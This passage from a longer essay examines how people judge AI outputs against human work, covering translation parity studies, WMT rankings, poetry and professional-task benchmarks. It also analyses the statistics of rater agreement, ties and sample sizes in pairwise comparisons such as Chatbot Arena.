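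One of the articles shows why. It describes an app that the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car". Within six sentences, the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one of those sentences may find the name acceptable, but a reader of the whole article would think it was about three different apps. Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so it had no way to keep the name consistent.

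The result for adequacy on whole articles is less secure than its significance test suggests. Four translators judged the same 50 articles, and the test treated their votes as independent, so one badly translated article could add four votes for the human version. The fluency results are stronger, which surprised the researchers because fluency was supposed to be the strength of this kind of system. They suggest that the mostly Chinese-speaking raters in the adequacy group may have rated the machine translations more favorably because they followed the Chinese more literally.

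Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found a different problem with the test set: only half of its Chinese sentences were originally written in Chinese. WMT's translators had produced the other half from English, so Microsoft's system was translating those sentences back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. In samples of about equal length, the original Chinese had a 13% higher ratio of distinct words to total words than the translated Chinese.

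Toral and colleagues had two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology rank translations by Microsoft, Google and a person. The raters read each article in order and could see the sentences before and after the one they were judging. A program converted the rankings into quality scores using a method somewhat like the Bradley–Terry model.

| Original language | Raters | Human score | Microsoft score | Significant difference |
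|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | All five | 0.77 | 1.06 | No |
| Chinese | All five | 1.94 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Chinese | Two professionals | 2.25 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Chinese | Three non-professionals | 1.32 | 0.94 | No |

The two professional translators distinguished the human translation from Microsoft's machine translation more clearly than the non-professional raters did, and they agreed with each other more often (a kappa of 0.25 versus 0.13). This fits the idea that less expert raters overlook fine differences, although two people are too few to show how translators in general would judge.

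The researchers also reanalysed the scores from Microsoft's own crowd workers. When they looked only at sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation led by about 5 points out of 100, a significant difference. On sentences originally written in English, the lead disappeared. The overall average combined the two groups, which hid the difference the crowd workers had seen in the first.

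The original tie therefore arose partly because there was little difference to find in the material, and partly because the format kept raters from seeing differences between sentences. Läubli and colleagues expected systems that can translate whole documents to narrow the gap, but they could not say by how much.

### Human translations in recent WMT evaluations

WMT's recent evaluations meet most of the objections from 2018. The 2025 round, reported in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), used whole documents, texts originally written in the source language, professional annotators, and harder texts for several genres. These conditions ought to favour human translators over the machines of 2018, but in 2025 the human translation reached the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat every other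 model in 14 of the 15 pairs.

The change seems to have come quickly. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reviews the WMT evaluations from 2022 to 2024 in which annotators marked and graded each error. A human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year, two human translations from English into German ranked 6th and 9th of 19, one from English into Spanish ranked 8th of 15, and one from Japanese into Chinese ranked 2nd of 15.

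These ranks compare machines with particular translations that WMT commissioned, not with the best that translators can do. Annotators marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of the human-translated segments. The 87% was for the translation from Chinese into English that came 12th of 16, the single exception before 2024. Kim and colleagues don't compare raw scores across years because the raters, guidelines and types of text changed, so some of the machines' apparent progress could be due to weaker human translations.

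A person working with a machine may translate better than either alone. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that its automatic judge gave machine translations edited by people an average rank of 1.3 across language pairs, compared with 13.3 for translations people made from scratch. The edited translations may be more polished, or the judge may give better ranks to wording that stays close to the source, as machine output tends to. Only human ratings could show which explanation is right. In Microsoft's 2018 test, human raters put corrected machine translations slightly below translations made from scratch, but the machine that produced those drafts was much weaker.

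According to *In the Blind* (2026), annotators in WMT's 2026 human evaluation of 48 systems still marked 561,481 errors in 102,060 items, or about 5.5 per item. They graded about half of the errors as major. However, Zouhar and colleagues reproduce an example from that evaluation that they call typical, and they consider the errors marked in it mostly subjective preferences.

Their own benchmark shows how machines can match human translators on average yet still fail in specific cases. Contributors submit a source text that machines translate badly, a correct human translation, and rules that describe the errors to look for. At least eight of ten machine translations must break a rule, and the human translation must satisfy them all. The first version has 3,456 source texts across 109 languages. These show that people can still correctly translate some text that leading models get wrong,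 but not how often machines fail in ordinary use, because contributors chose the texts for their difficulty.

### Poems that readers preferred

Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, found that people who were not poetry experts correctly told human poems from machine ones 46.6% of the time. Dibia notes that readers also rated the machine poems higher on rhythm and beauty.

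The readers' 46.6% accuracy over more than 16,000 judgments is too far below 50% to be chance, so the two kinds of poem were not entirely indistinguishable, despite the paper's title. Readers noticed some difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it, much as judges did with GPT-4.5 in the Turing test. Porter and Machery think readers liked the machine poems because they were simpler and easier to understand, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for the incoherence of a machine.

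The preference for machine poems is therefore good evidence of what casual readers enjoy, but weaker evidence that the poems were better as poetry, since someone who knows a poet's work might value the complexity that put these readers off. Chakrabarty and colleagues found such a split between experts and casual readers of prose. The two groups may want different things from fiction, so the split does not prove the experts right. But a developer who collects votes only from casual readers would never learn that experts disagree.

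Developers also cannot count on experts to keep preferring human writing, because the trained writers' preference for it disappeared once the researchers trained the model on an author's books.

### Professional work and medical answers

Graders can't tell from a quick reading which of two spreadsheets or legal memos is better. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, gives them much more time. Its tasks cover 44 occupations, come from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and typically take a professional about seven hours. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, experts in the relevant occupation saw the request and any supporting files, and ranked unlabelled work by a person and by models.

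Each comparison took over an hour on average, whereas the crowdworkers who read GPT-3's stories were paid for about a minute and a half per text. The researchers collected nine comparisons per task, for a total of 1,980 comparisons, or about 2,000 hours of expert work, per model. Even so, two experts agreed only 71% of the time.

The best model in the original test, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, and the human work won the other 52.4%. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the best models as approaching parity with experts, but counting ties in the model's favor makes the contest look closer than it was. If 10% of all comparisons had been ties, the human work would have won 52.4/(52.4 + 37.6), or 58%, of the rest. The paper also states that models did at least as well as people in "just over half the tasks", which doesn't match the 47.6%.

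The experts' most common written reason for preferring the human work was that a model had not fully followed the instructions. Claude did especially well on layout and formatting, and GPT-5 on accuracy. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and when the researchers told it to check its files for them before submitting, its win rate rose by five percentage points. So some of the gap between people and models came from visible defects that were fairly easy to fix.

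Those scores are now more than a year old. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had won or tied 70.9% of its comparisons with professionals. The professionals won the other 29.1%, so the model won more often than it lost unless more than two fifths of the comparisons were ties. OpenAI designed the benchmark and makes some of the competing models. The tasks also come with complete instructions, while professionals often have to work out what a client needs.

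OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) tested parity in medicine differently, by measuring whether experts could improve a model's answers. Physicians wrote the best reply they could to health conversations with a chatbot, some without help and others starting from replies by OpenAI's models. Those given replies from the September 2024 models improved on them, but those given replies from the April 2025 models did not, on average.

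The scores came from a language model that checked each reply against criteria written by physicians, not from people comparing the replies. Long, thorough answers can satisfy more criteria than short ones, and physicians don't usually write to patients at such length. A physician might also have improved a reply by correcting something the criteria didn't cover, which wouldn't have raised its score.

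## Agreement and ties when raters compare two strong outputs

In GDPval, two experts agreed 71% of the time. Whether that is low depends on how much the outputs differed in quality, because even careful raters often disagree about outputs that are nearly equal. They disagree more often when the preference margin is smaller.

### From preference margin to agreement

Suppose every rater has to name a winner and picks output 1 with probability p. Two independent raters both pick output 1 with probability p², and both pick output 2 with probability (1 − p)². Since p = 1/2 + δ,

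agreement = (1/2 + δ)² + (1/2 − δ)² = 1/2 + 2δ².

| Preference margin δ | Split of the votes | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50–50 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 55–45 | 50.5% |
| 0.1 | 60–40 | 52% |
| 0.2 | 70–30 | 58% |
| 0.3 | 80–20 | 68% |
| 0.4 | 90–10 | 82% |

Agreement between raters depends on the square of the margin, so it barely changes while the margin is small. A 60–40 split is a real preference and puts the vote share ten points from even, but it raises agreement only two points above what coin tosses would produce. Low agreement on a close pair is therefore no evidence of careless rating, and agreement is a poor way to detect small differences.

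The formula gives the same result when raters are guessing as when they have opposing preferences. In the earlier example, half the raters choose the blunt reply with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, so two randomly chosen raters agree half the time, as two guessers would. But a rater who judged the pair twice, without remembering the first answer, would repeat it 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with 50% for a guesser.

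Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, can change with the order in which outputs are shown even when raters' judgments stay the same. If every pair has a margin of 0.3 and the researcher always puts the stronger output first, each rater chooses the first output 80% of the time. Two raters then agree 68% of the time, which is also the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is zero. If the researcher shuffles the order instead, each position receives half the votes, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is (0.68 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.36. With shuffled pairs, kappa equals 4δ², where δ is the margin, so it is only 0.04 at a margin of 0.1.

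### Averaging over prompts

A contest between two models covers many prompts, and the margin can differ from one prompt to the next. If δᵢ is the margin on prompt i, average agreement is 1/2 plus twice the average of δᵢ². An average of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

agreement = 1/2 + 2(mean δ)² + 2 Var(δᵢ).

The overall win rate averages preferences across prompts, so equal win rates do not show that raters have lost the ability to tell outputs apart. Two models might answer equal numbers of coding questions and requests for letters. If 95% of raters prefer the first model on every coding question and 95% prefer the second on every letter, each model wins half the votes, yet two raters judging the same pair of answers agree 90.5% of the time. If the models' answers are so alike that every rater guesses, each model still wins half the votes, but raters agree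 only 50% of the time. To distinguish these cases, a researcher needs several people to judge the same two answers to the same prompt.

The two best-known sources of chatbot votes differ in how many people judge the same answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced both. MT-Bench is a fixed set of 80 questions with follow-ups, and several experts judged the same answers. Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes. Lee found that more than 99.9% of prompts on Arena had received only one vote for a given pair of models.

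Arena votes therefore can't show how much people agree about particular answers. Lee tries to split the variation in votes into variation between prompts and variation within them. The median values are 0.102 and 0.000 for Arena, and 0.066 and 0.015 for MT-Bench. Lee concludes from these that a fixed set of questions makes preferences more consistent. But a prompt with only one vote has a win rate of either 0% or 100%, so the calculation finds no variation within the prompt and counts all the noise as differences between prompts. The Arena figure for variation between prompts mixes this noise with real differences, so it is shaky support for Lee's conclusion.

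MT-Bench does allow the check. When both experts named a winner, they agreed 81% of the time. Lee puts the median margin between two models on MT-Bench at 0.285, which would give 66% agreement if the margin were the same on every question. To reach 81% from overall win rates alone, the typical margin would have to be about 0.39, and since half of the 15 model pairs had margins of 0.285 or less, the winners of the rest would have needed nearly every vote. It is much more likely that the margins varied from question to question, and that the experts agreed about individual answers more than the overall win rates suggest. (The comparison is rough, because Lee's median gives every pair of models equal weight and the agreement figure may not.)

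### A model of ties

So far every rater has had to name a winner. When raters may also call a tie, the Bradley–Terry model needs an extra term, and Davidson's model is a standard way to add one. Give each output a strength π, which is exp(βq) in the earlier notation. Then

P(tie) = ν√(π₁π₂) / (π₁ + π₂ + ν√(π₁π₂)),

and the rest of the probability goes to the two outputs in proportion to their strengths. The parameter ν (nu) measures how readily raters call ties. At ν = 0 nobody calls one, and the Bradley–Terry model returns. Changing ν does not change how the decisive votes split, so it leaves the preference margin alone.

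With ν = 0.5 and equal strengths, the tie rate is 0.5/2.5 = 20%. If one output is nine times as strong as the other, the square root is 3 and the tie rate is 1.5/11.5 = 13%.

| Strength ratio (ν = 0.5) | Stronger output wins | Weaker output wins | Tie | Margin among decisive votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0 |
| 3:1 | 62% | 21% | 18% | 0.25 |
| 9:1 | 78% | 9% | 13% | 0.4 |
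| 99:1 | 94% | 1% | 5% | 0.49 |

The tie rate falls slowly as the gap between outputs widens. It is only about a third lower when the stronger output wins nine times out of ten than when the two are equal. A change of a few points in the tie rate could therefore reflect a large change in the gap, or just as well a slightly different ν. With ν = 2, equal outputs would tie half the time.

The votes on a single pair are enough to estimate ν and the ratio of strengths, but they can't separate the quality gap from the raters' sensitivity, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The tie model also assumes that a tie means the outputs seemed about equally good, but some raters call a tie because they didn't read closely or because neither output was useful.

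### Tie rates on Chatbot Arena

Lee examined pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes and found that ties were more common when the two models were closely matched, as Davidson's model predicts. Across all pairs, the median tie rate was 11.4%, one pair in ten had a rate above 22.9%, and tie rate and margin had a correlation of −0.575. Among pairs with a margin of 0.1 or less, the median tie rate was 21.1%.

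The 21.1% figure for close pairs comes from very few pairs. Lee counts only six close pairs among 34 well-sampled ones. The paper also gives the 10th percentile of the margins as 0.082 in one place and 0.133 in another. If the higher value applies to the pairs used to calculate the tie rates, fewer than a tenth of them were close, and the 21.1% may come from fewer than six pairs.

If the figures are taken at face value, ties increase more steeply as the margin shrinks than the model predicts. A ν of about 0.54 reproduces the 21.1% ties on the close pairs but gives about 17% at Lee's median Arena margin of 0.32, well above the 11.4% in the data. Arena voters may call ties more readily when comparing some models than others, or the handful of close pairs may be unusual.

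How ties are treated also affects the reported margin. Researchers who drop ties, as Lee mostly does, measure preference only among raters who had one. Those who count a tie as half a vote for each side shrink the margin by the tie rate, so with 21% ties a margin of 0.133 falls to 0.105, as Lee reports at the lower end of the distribution. Results that use different conventions aren't comparable, though neither convention is wrong.

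Raters can call more ties when one output has a clear lead than when the two are nearly level. In the 2018 translation test, the tie rate was highest for the fluency of whole articles, where the human translation had its clearest lead, and lowest for the adequacy of single sentences, where the two translations were nearly level. What raters were asked to judge and how much text they saw affected the tie rate more than the size of the lead did.

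### Agreement as the gap narrows

The MT-Bench paper is often cited for the claim that agreement rises with the gap between models. It reports a rise from about 70% to nearly 100%, but this is agreement between GPT-4 and people, not among people. Two different judges agree with probability 1/2 + 2δ₁δ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the amounts by which each judge's probability of choosing a given output exceeds 1/2. Agreement rises with the gap whenever both judges lean the same way, and it drops below 50% on a pair where they lean in opposite directions. Zheng and colleagues still found about 70% agreement for the models closest in win rate, which suggests that the judges agreed on particular answers even when neither model was better overall. Their models also varied widely in strength, from LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant, to GPT-4.

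To test judges on similar answers, the researchers sampled GPT-3.5 twice on each question. They describe some of the resulting answers as indistinguishable even to people. When GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, it gave the same verdict for 65% of the pairs and favoured whichever answer came first for most of the rest. But the AI judges they tested always called a tie when the two answers were identical. A judge can therefore recognise identical texts as equal and still pick a winner on irrelevant grounds when two different texts are equally good.

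People seem more willing to call a tie when both outputs are strong. *Aya Model* (2024) introduced a multilingual language model and compared its answers with those of two older models and Aya Safe, a closely related model. On English prompts, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 81.5% and 86% of the time in the comparisons with the older models, but 64% of the time in the comparison with Aya Safe. In Arabic and French, agreement on the Aya Safe comparison was below 60%. The researchers explain that GPT-4 tended to pick a winner where people more often called a tie. Some of the drop in agreement therefore came from a difference in how readily GPT-4 and people called ties, rather than from opposite preferences.

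Measured agreement among people on MT-Bench depends heavily on the statistic used. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports raw agreement of 82.7% but a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.478, and treats the raw figure as inflated by chance. If the experts had named each side equally often, 82.7% would correspond to a chance-corrected value of about 0.65. The lower alpha must come from the experts naming one side more often or from a different treatment of ties, so it isn't a better measure of how well they could judge. An alpha for pairs listed in a fixed order would have the same weakness as the kappa of zero above.

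Raters agreed much less in a study of persuasive writing. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) had 288 people judge pairs of arguments for banning single-use plastics, all written by one language model. Each person chose the better argument in ten pairs from a pool of 50, with no option to call a tie. Two raters judging the same pair agreed 56.0% of the time, and alpha was 0.118.

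These two numbers are almost exactly consistent, since 56% agreement with shuffled pairs should give a kappa of 0.12. The formula implies a typical margin of about 0.17, or a 67–33 split. The researchers attribute the low agreement to the subjectivity of persuasion, which would mean that raters saw a difference but disagreed about it. But raters had to choose one argument, so some may have seen no difference and guessed. If 40% picked at random and the rest favoured the same argument 80 to 20, the margin would shrink from 0.3 to 0.18, and agreement would also be about 56%. A tie button, or a repeat of the same pairs, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

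The majority vote was still informative even though agreement between individual raters was low. Each pair had about 58 votes, enough to average out most of the randomness in single votes, and an AI judge, GPT-5-mini, matched the human majority on 72% of the pairs.

An overall agreement rate also doesn't show which pairs the disagreements fall on. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) simulated judges that all agreed equally often with human comparisons, but some made their errors on close pairs and others on pairs far apart in quality. The more a judge's errors fell on distant pairs, the less its verdicts matched the true ranking. For ranking a whole field of models, a judge that gets obvious pairs right and settles close ones by length is therefore much better than one that does the opposite. But if someone uses that judge to find out which of the two best models is better, it will choose by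 length, and its high overall agreement rate doesn't show this.

### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

The results so far come from different raters, models and questions, so they can't show whether people are getting worse at comparing outputs. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) kept the models fixed. It used votes from Arena, where a voter can prefer either answer, call a tie or say that both are bad, and learns the models' names only afterwards. The researchers selected 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, cast from May 2023 to August 2024. Neither model in a pair could have been updated, because each was a dated version from its developer or had published weights.

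They then compared votes on the same pair at different times. If each model's answers stay the same, any change must come from the voters, their prompts or the website.

| Vote on the same pair of models | Average share | Monthly change, May 2023 to August 2024 | Monthly change, January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | 17.1% | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| One answer wins | 63.9% | −1.62 | −1.96 |
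| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | 66.7% | +0.13 | 0.00 |

Voters rejected both answers more and more often. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. When voters did name a winner in 2024, though, they picked the stronger model as often at the end as at the start. (The last row of the table leaves out pairs with almost equal ratings, where "stronger" would mean little.)

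Chen and colleagues explain this with an acceptance threshold. A voter says that both answers are bad when neither reaches the threshold, and otherwise compares them. If people come to expect more of AI, the threshold rises and more pairs fail it, but choosing the better of two answers doesn't require a threshold. A voter might also read more closely and notice more flaws. Both changes make a voter harder to please, and researchers can't distinguish them using the votes.

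The researchers tested several other explanations:

- Harder prompts would also produce more rejections. Adjusting for language, subject and difficulty left a rise of 1.63 points a month, and on easy English prompts it was 1.30. The log holds no prompt text, so these adjustments rely on labels.
- A company can serve a fixed model with new settings. For models whose answers stayed about the same length, the rise was 1.16 points.
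- Arena's voting page changed 56 times. Within the periods between changes, the rise was 1.03 points.
- New voters might be harsher than the people they joined. But the share rose by 1.90 points a month within the same voter, and by 2.30 when the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart. "The same voter" here means the same network address, which several people can share.

Newcomers also became harsher over time. In their first recorded vote, people who arrived a month later were 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers from a given pair. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make voters measurably more likely to reject both answers in the next, which suggests that standards rise with long exposure to better AI rather than after a single good answer. But the average quality of the models on Arena rose almost in a straight line over the period, so the data can't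 separate its effect from that of anything else that grew steadily.

The drift was also common to nearly all the models. Of the 18 with enough votes, 17 seemed to be getting worse, by an average of 1.40 points a month. Subtracting from each model's decline the monthly change on pairs that didn't include it reduced the average to 0.19 points. Meanwhile the available models improved, and a typical one from August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers in 20.6% of all Arena comparisons at the end, up from 19.4% at the start.

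### What the steady share rules out

If Arena's voters had become careless or less able to tell these models apart, the stronger model's share of decisive votes would have moved toward 50%. Over the 7.4 months of data from 2024, the 95% interval for the change in that share runs from −1.9 to +1.9 points. If every pair had the same quality gap, a 1.9-point drop would mean that rater sensitivity fell by only about 12%. Voters therefore probably did not become much worse at telling the same pairs of models apart during that period.

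The evidence for 2023 is weaker. The stronger model's share dropped 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes on a small set of early models, and only partly recovered. Including 2023 changes the average little because 92% of the votes are from 2024.

Decisive votes fell by about 14 percentage points in 2024, and the stronger model's share is calculated only from those that remained. If the comparisons that dropped out were mostly hard ones, the rest would have been easier on average, which could have hidden a small decline in raters' sensitivity.

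The flat tie rate can also be read in more than one way. It is less certain, and over 2024 the change could have been anything from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 5. Because decisive votes shrank while ties stayed level, the average trends imply that ties rose from about 21% to about 26% of the votes that didn't reject both answers. Rising standards may have turned decisive votes into rejections and left ties alone. But the totals would be the same if some ties had become rejections while an equal number of decisive votes became ties, which would mean voters were finding acceptable answers harder to tell apart.

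None of this shows how well people can compare newer models, which may be much closer in quality. In the Bradley–Terry model, the stronger model's 66.7% share of decisive votes corresponds to a product of rater sensitivity and quality gap of about 0.69. If the gap between the next two models is a fifth as large and raters are just as sensitive, the better one will win only 53.5% of decisive votes, and two raters will agree 50.2% of the time, compared with 55.6% before. The raters' votes would look much more like guesses even though their ability had not changed.

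Raters may also be worse at noticing the differences that remain between strong outputs. A voter who easily sees that one answer ignored the question may be unable to tell which of two fluent proofs contains a mistake. The models in the Arena study all date from August 2024 or earlier, so the steady share mostly reflects differences that were easier to see.

More recent data in Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* point to closer contests. Prolific recruits people for online research, and its study includes votes up to June 2026. As the field filled with similar models, more comparisons became near ties on substance. The more effective answer still won more often than a longer or more flattering but less effective one, but the gap narrowed. AI models scored the substance of the answers, so the near ties are evidence that outputs became more alike on those scores, but they don't measure how often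 people called a tie.

### People who call ties more readily

HUMAINE also helps explain why two groups of raters can report different tie rates for the same models. Its 23,707 participants, from Britain and the United States, each talked to two anonymous models about a subject they chose. They compared the models on four dimensions, including task performance and communication style, then named an overall winner or called a tie.

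Prolific tried to predict these verdicts. When raters named a winner, the best predictions based on the conversations were right about 66% of the time, and information about the rater added almost nothing. The rater's own history did help predict whether they would name a winner at all. It raised the AUC from 0.56 to between 0.65 and 0.70, which means the predictions would rank a randomly chosen decisive vote as more likely to be decisive than a randomly chosen tie about two times in three. This modest improvement suggests that readiness to name a winner is partly a stable habit.

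The report concludes that people mostly agree on which answer is better when they pick one, but differ in whether they pick one. The evidence for that difference is stronger than the evidence for agreement. Because participants held their own conversations, the study can't directly measure whether two people would choose the same answer. The predictions' 66% success rate implies an average margin of at least 0.16 and so, by the formula above, at least 55% agreement between two people who read the same conversations. The true figure could be much higher, because the predictions may miss what decides close comparisons, such as whether the advice suited the person's situation. Prolific hasn't yet had participants repeat the same comparisons, so it doesn't know how much of the remaining disagreement is chance.

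Raters also differed in how they reached a verdict. In about 42% of decisive votes, they favoured the overall winner on nearly every dimension. In another 41%, they favoured the winner on some dimensions and called ties on the others, and in 17% they favoured the loser on at least one dimension. A rater who had shown one of the study's finer judging patterns was, on average, 2.7 times as likely to show it again as chance would predict. Age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the differences in how people judged, so balancing a panel on those characteristics will do little to balance how readily its members call ties.

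In Davidson's model, such differences amount to a separate ν for each rater. Suppose two raters each compare 100 pairs of equally good answers, one with ν = 0.1 and the other with ν = 2. The first will call about 5 ties and the second about 50, for a combined tie rate of 27%. A panel of raters all like the first would report about 5% on the same answers, with the same preference margin of zero. Dropping ties from the two raters' dataset would give the first rater about twice the weight of the second, because the first names a winner about twice as often.

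## How many judgments a close comparison needs

If the better of two models wins 53.5% of decisive votes, the worse one will come out ahead in about one in five samples of 100 votes. More votes make this mistake less likely, but the number needed rises steeply as the margin shrinks.

To decide whether a lead could be luck, researchers usually calculate how often two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven. If this would happen less than 5% of the time, they call the result significant. Statistical power is the chance that a study will get a significant result when the models really do differ.

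*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) gives the example of two dialogue systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. A study of 100 people has more than 80% power to detect this preference, while a study of 25 people has only about 30%. When the smaller study does detect the preference, it exaggerates it, because at least 18 of the 25 people (72%) have to choose the same system for the result to be significant.

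### The sample-size formula

With n votes and a win probability p, the standard error of the vote share (its typical distance from p) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a close pair, p(1 − p) is nearly 1/4, so the standard error is about 1/(2√n). If the two outputs are equally good, the vote share falls within z₁ = 1.96 standard errors of one half 95% of the time. A result is therefore significant at the 5% level when the share is more than z₁/(2√n) from one half.

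If the true margin is δ, vote shares cluster around 1/2 + δ. For 90% of them to pass the threshold, 1/2 + δ has to be a further 1.28 standard errors beyond it. Call that number z₂. So δ = (z₁ + z₂)/(2√n), and solving for n gives

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²).

With 5% significance and 90% power, this is 2.63/δ².

| Preference margin δ | Split of the votes | Decisive votes needed | Chance of a significant result from 100 votes |
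|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60–40 | 263 | 46% |
| 0.06 | 56–44 | about 731 | 18% |
| 0.02 | 52–48 | about 6,575 | 5% |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed. This number excludes ties, so if a fifth of judgments are ties, detecting a margin of 0.02 takes more than 8,000 judgments. In GDPval, where experts spent over an hour on each comparison, that would be several years of full-time work for one person.

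*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether language models favour their own answers when judging, provides a rough check on the formula. Its power calculation gave about 114 observations as the number needed to detect a 65% win rate at the same significance and power. The formula gives 117, slightly more because it rounds p(1 − p) up to 1/4.

For the 52–48 pair in the last row of the table, 100 votes rarely give a significant result, and even a significant result can be misleading. The winner then has at least 61 votes, and about one time in eight it is the worse model.

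### Small studies before the current models

Card and colleagues examined human evaluations in 41 papers from EMNLP 2019, a leading conference on language technology. The papers contained 117 comparisons between a new model and the best earlier one, all using rating scales. In 69% of them, people rated 100 texts or fewer, and the most common number of ratings per text was three.

The researchers simulated such studies to find out what differences they could detect, using the variation between raters and between texts in several large datasets. When ratings varied as much as they did in most of those datasets, 100 texts with three ratings each gave adequate power only if the models differed by at least a fifth of the scale, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Even when ratings varied less, detecting a difference of 0.2 points required ten or more ratings per text. About a third of the experiments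 didn't report how many ratings each text received, so their power is hard to judge.

A study large enough to compare weak models may be too small to compare stronger ones. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, notes that texts from strong models may differ less often or more subtly, so detecting the differences takes more judgments. It also reports a median of 100 texts per human evaluation.

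### Spreading votes over prompts

Lee extends the calculation to margins that vary from prompt to prompt. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its main data cover 34 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena and 15 from MT-Bench. Lee measures a vote's information by how strongly, on average, it counts against the hypothesis that the two outputs are equally likely to win. For a margin δ of up to 0.25, this lies between 2δ² and 2.25δ², so a vote at a margin of 0.02 carries about a twenty-fifth as much information as one at 0.10.

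Researchers sometimes need far fewer votes if they choose which prompts to collect them on. Suppose there are ten equally common types of prompt, and one model leads by 0.3 on one type and ties on the other nine. Its average lead is 0.03, which would take about 2,900 votes spread evenly over the types to detect. About 30 votes would be enough if they were all on the type where the model leads.

Lee describes a two-stage method for finding that type. Researchers first collect a few votes on every type, then spend the rest of the budget on the types with the largest margins. Lee suggests at least 10 × ln(m) votes per type when there are m types, or about 23 for each of the ten. The whole study would take roughly 260 votes. But it would show only that one model is better at, say, coding, not that users would notice much difference overall.

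If the model instead leads by 0.03 on all ten types, concentrating votes on some of them doesn't help, and the first stage is wasted. Lee proves that when the difference could be anywhere, no plan does substantially better in the worst case than giving each type votes in proportion to how common it is. Any other plan gives some type less than its proportional share, and the difference might be in that type.

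To see which situation is more typical, Lee replayed the method on existing votes. On Arena, it did not help on average and sometimes reduced power. On MT-Bench, it raised average power from 0.067 to 0.081, though most pairs showed no improvement. Lee calls the gains meaningful, but both methods were detecting very little, since a test at the 5% level finds a difference between equal models 5% of the time.

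Lee argues that a carefully chosen set of questions helps more than clever allocation. For the same pairs of models, preferences varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Arena as on MT-Bench. Part of that gap may be noise from Arena prompts with a single vote. Variation between prompts also doesn't by itself increase the number of votes needed, because if every vote uses a new prompt, the standard error for a given number of votes depends only on the overall win rate.

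Variation between prompts increases the number of votes needed when several people judge the same answers. Suppose a model leads by 0.35 on half the prompts and trails by 0.25 on the other half, for an average margin of 0.05. About 1,050 votes are enough if each vote uses a new prompt, but the comparison needs about 1,820 if each prompt gets three votes. A researcher who also wants to measure agreement on particular answers has to collect the extra votes.

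A fixed set of questions could also reduce the number of votes needed by producing larger margins. Lee writes that MT-Bench does this, but the paper's figures show a slightly smaller median margin on MT-Bench than on Arena. At equal vote counts of 50 or 100, Lee finds differences easier to detect on MT-Bench, but that comparison seems to include many more Arena pairs than the original 34. The two sides would then cover different models, and the advantage may come from MT-Bench's models differing more in quality.

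There is stronger evidence that some comparisons need far more votes than people collect. The six close pairs on Arena, with margins of 0.10 or less, had a median margin of 0.072, which requires about 506 votes. The three close pairs on MT-Bench had a median margin of 0.037, which requires about 1,878. These medians come from very few pairs, so they are better read as examples than as typical values.

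Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes to estimate the margin before planning a full study. In the paper's example, a 50-vote pilot gives a 56% win rate, which implies that the full study needs 731 votes. But the 95% interval for that win rate runs from about 42% to 70%, so the true requirement could be as low as 66 votes or impossibly large, and the model that lost the pilot might be the better one. A pilot this small is too imprecise to measure the margin between two close models, though it can reveal an obvious winner.

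### Two votes out of 57,477

A large vote total doesn't guarantee a secure ranking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. Their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes, and recalculates the ranking to confirm the change. In a dataset of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) changed which model ranked first.

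The two leaders were versions of GPT-4 released a few months apart, with almost identical scores. Both of the removed votes were losses by one of these versions to much weaker models, Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. (The paper is inconsistent about which version was first and which had lost.)

Arena calculates scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a surprising result moves a score more than an expected one. If a model is expected to beat a weak opponent 95% of the time, a loss lowers its score about 19 times as much as a win raises it. Removing two such losses raised the second-placed model's score slightly, which was enough to put it first because the gap was so small.

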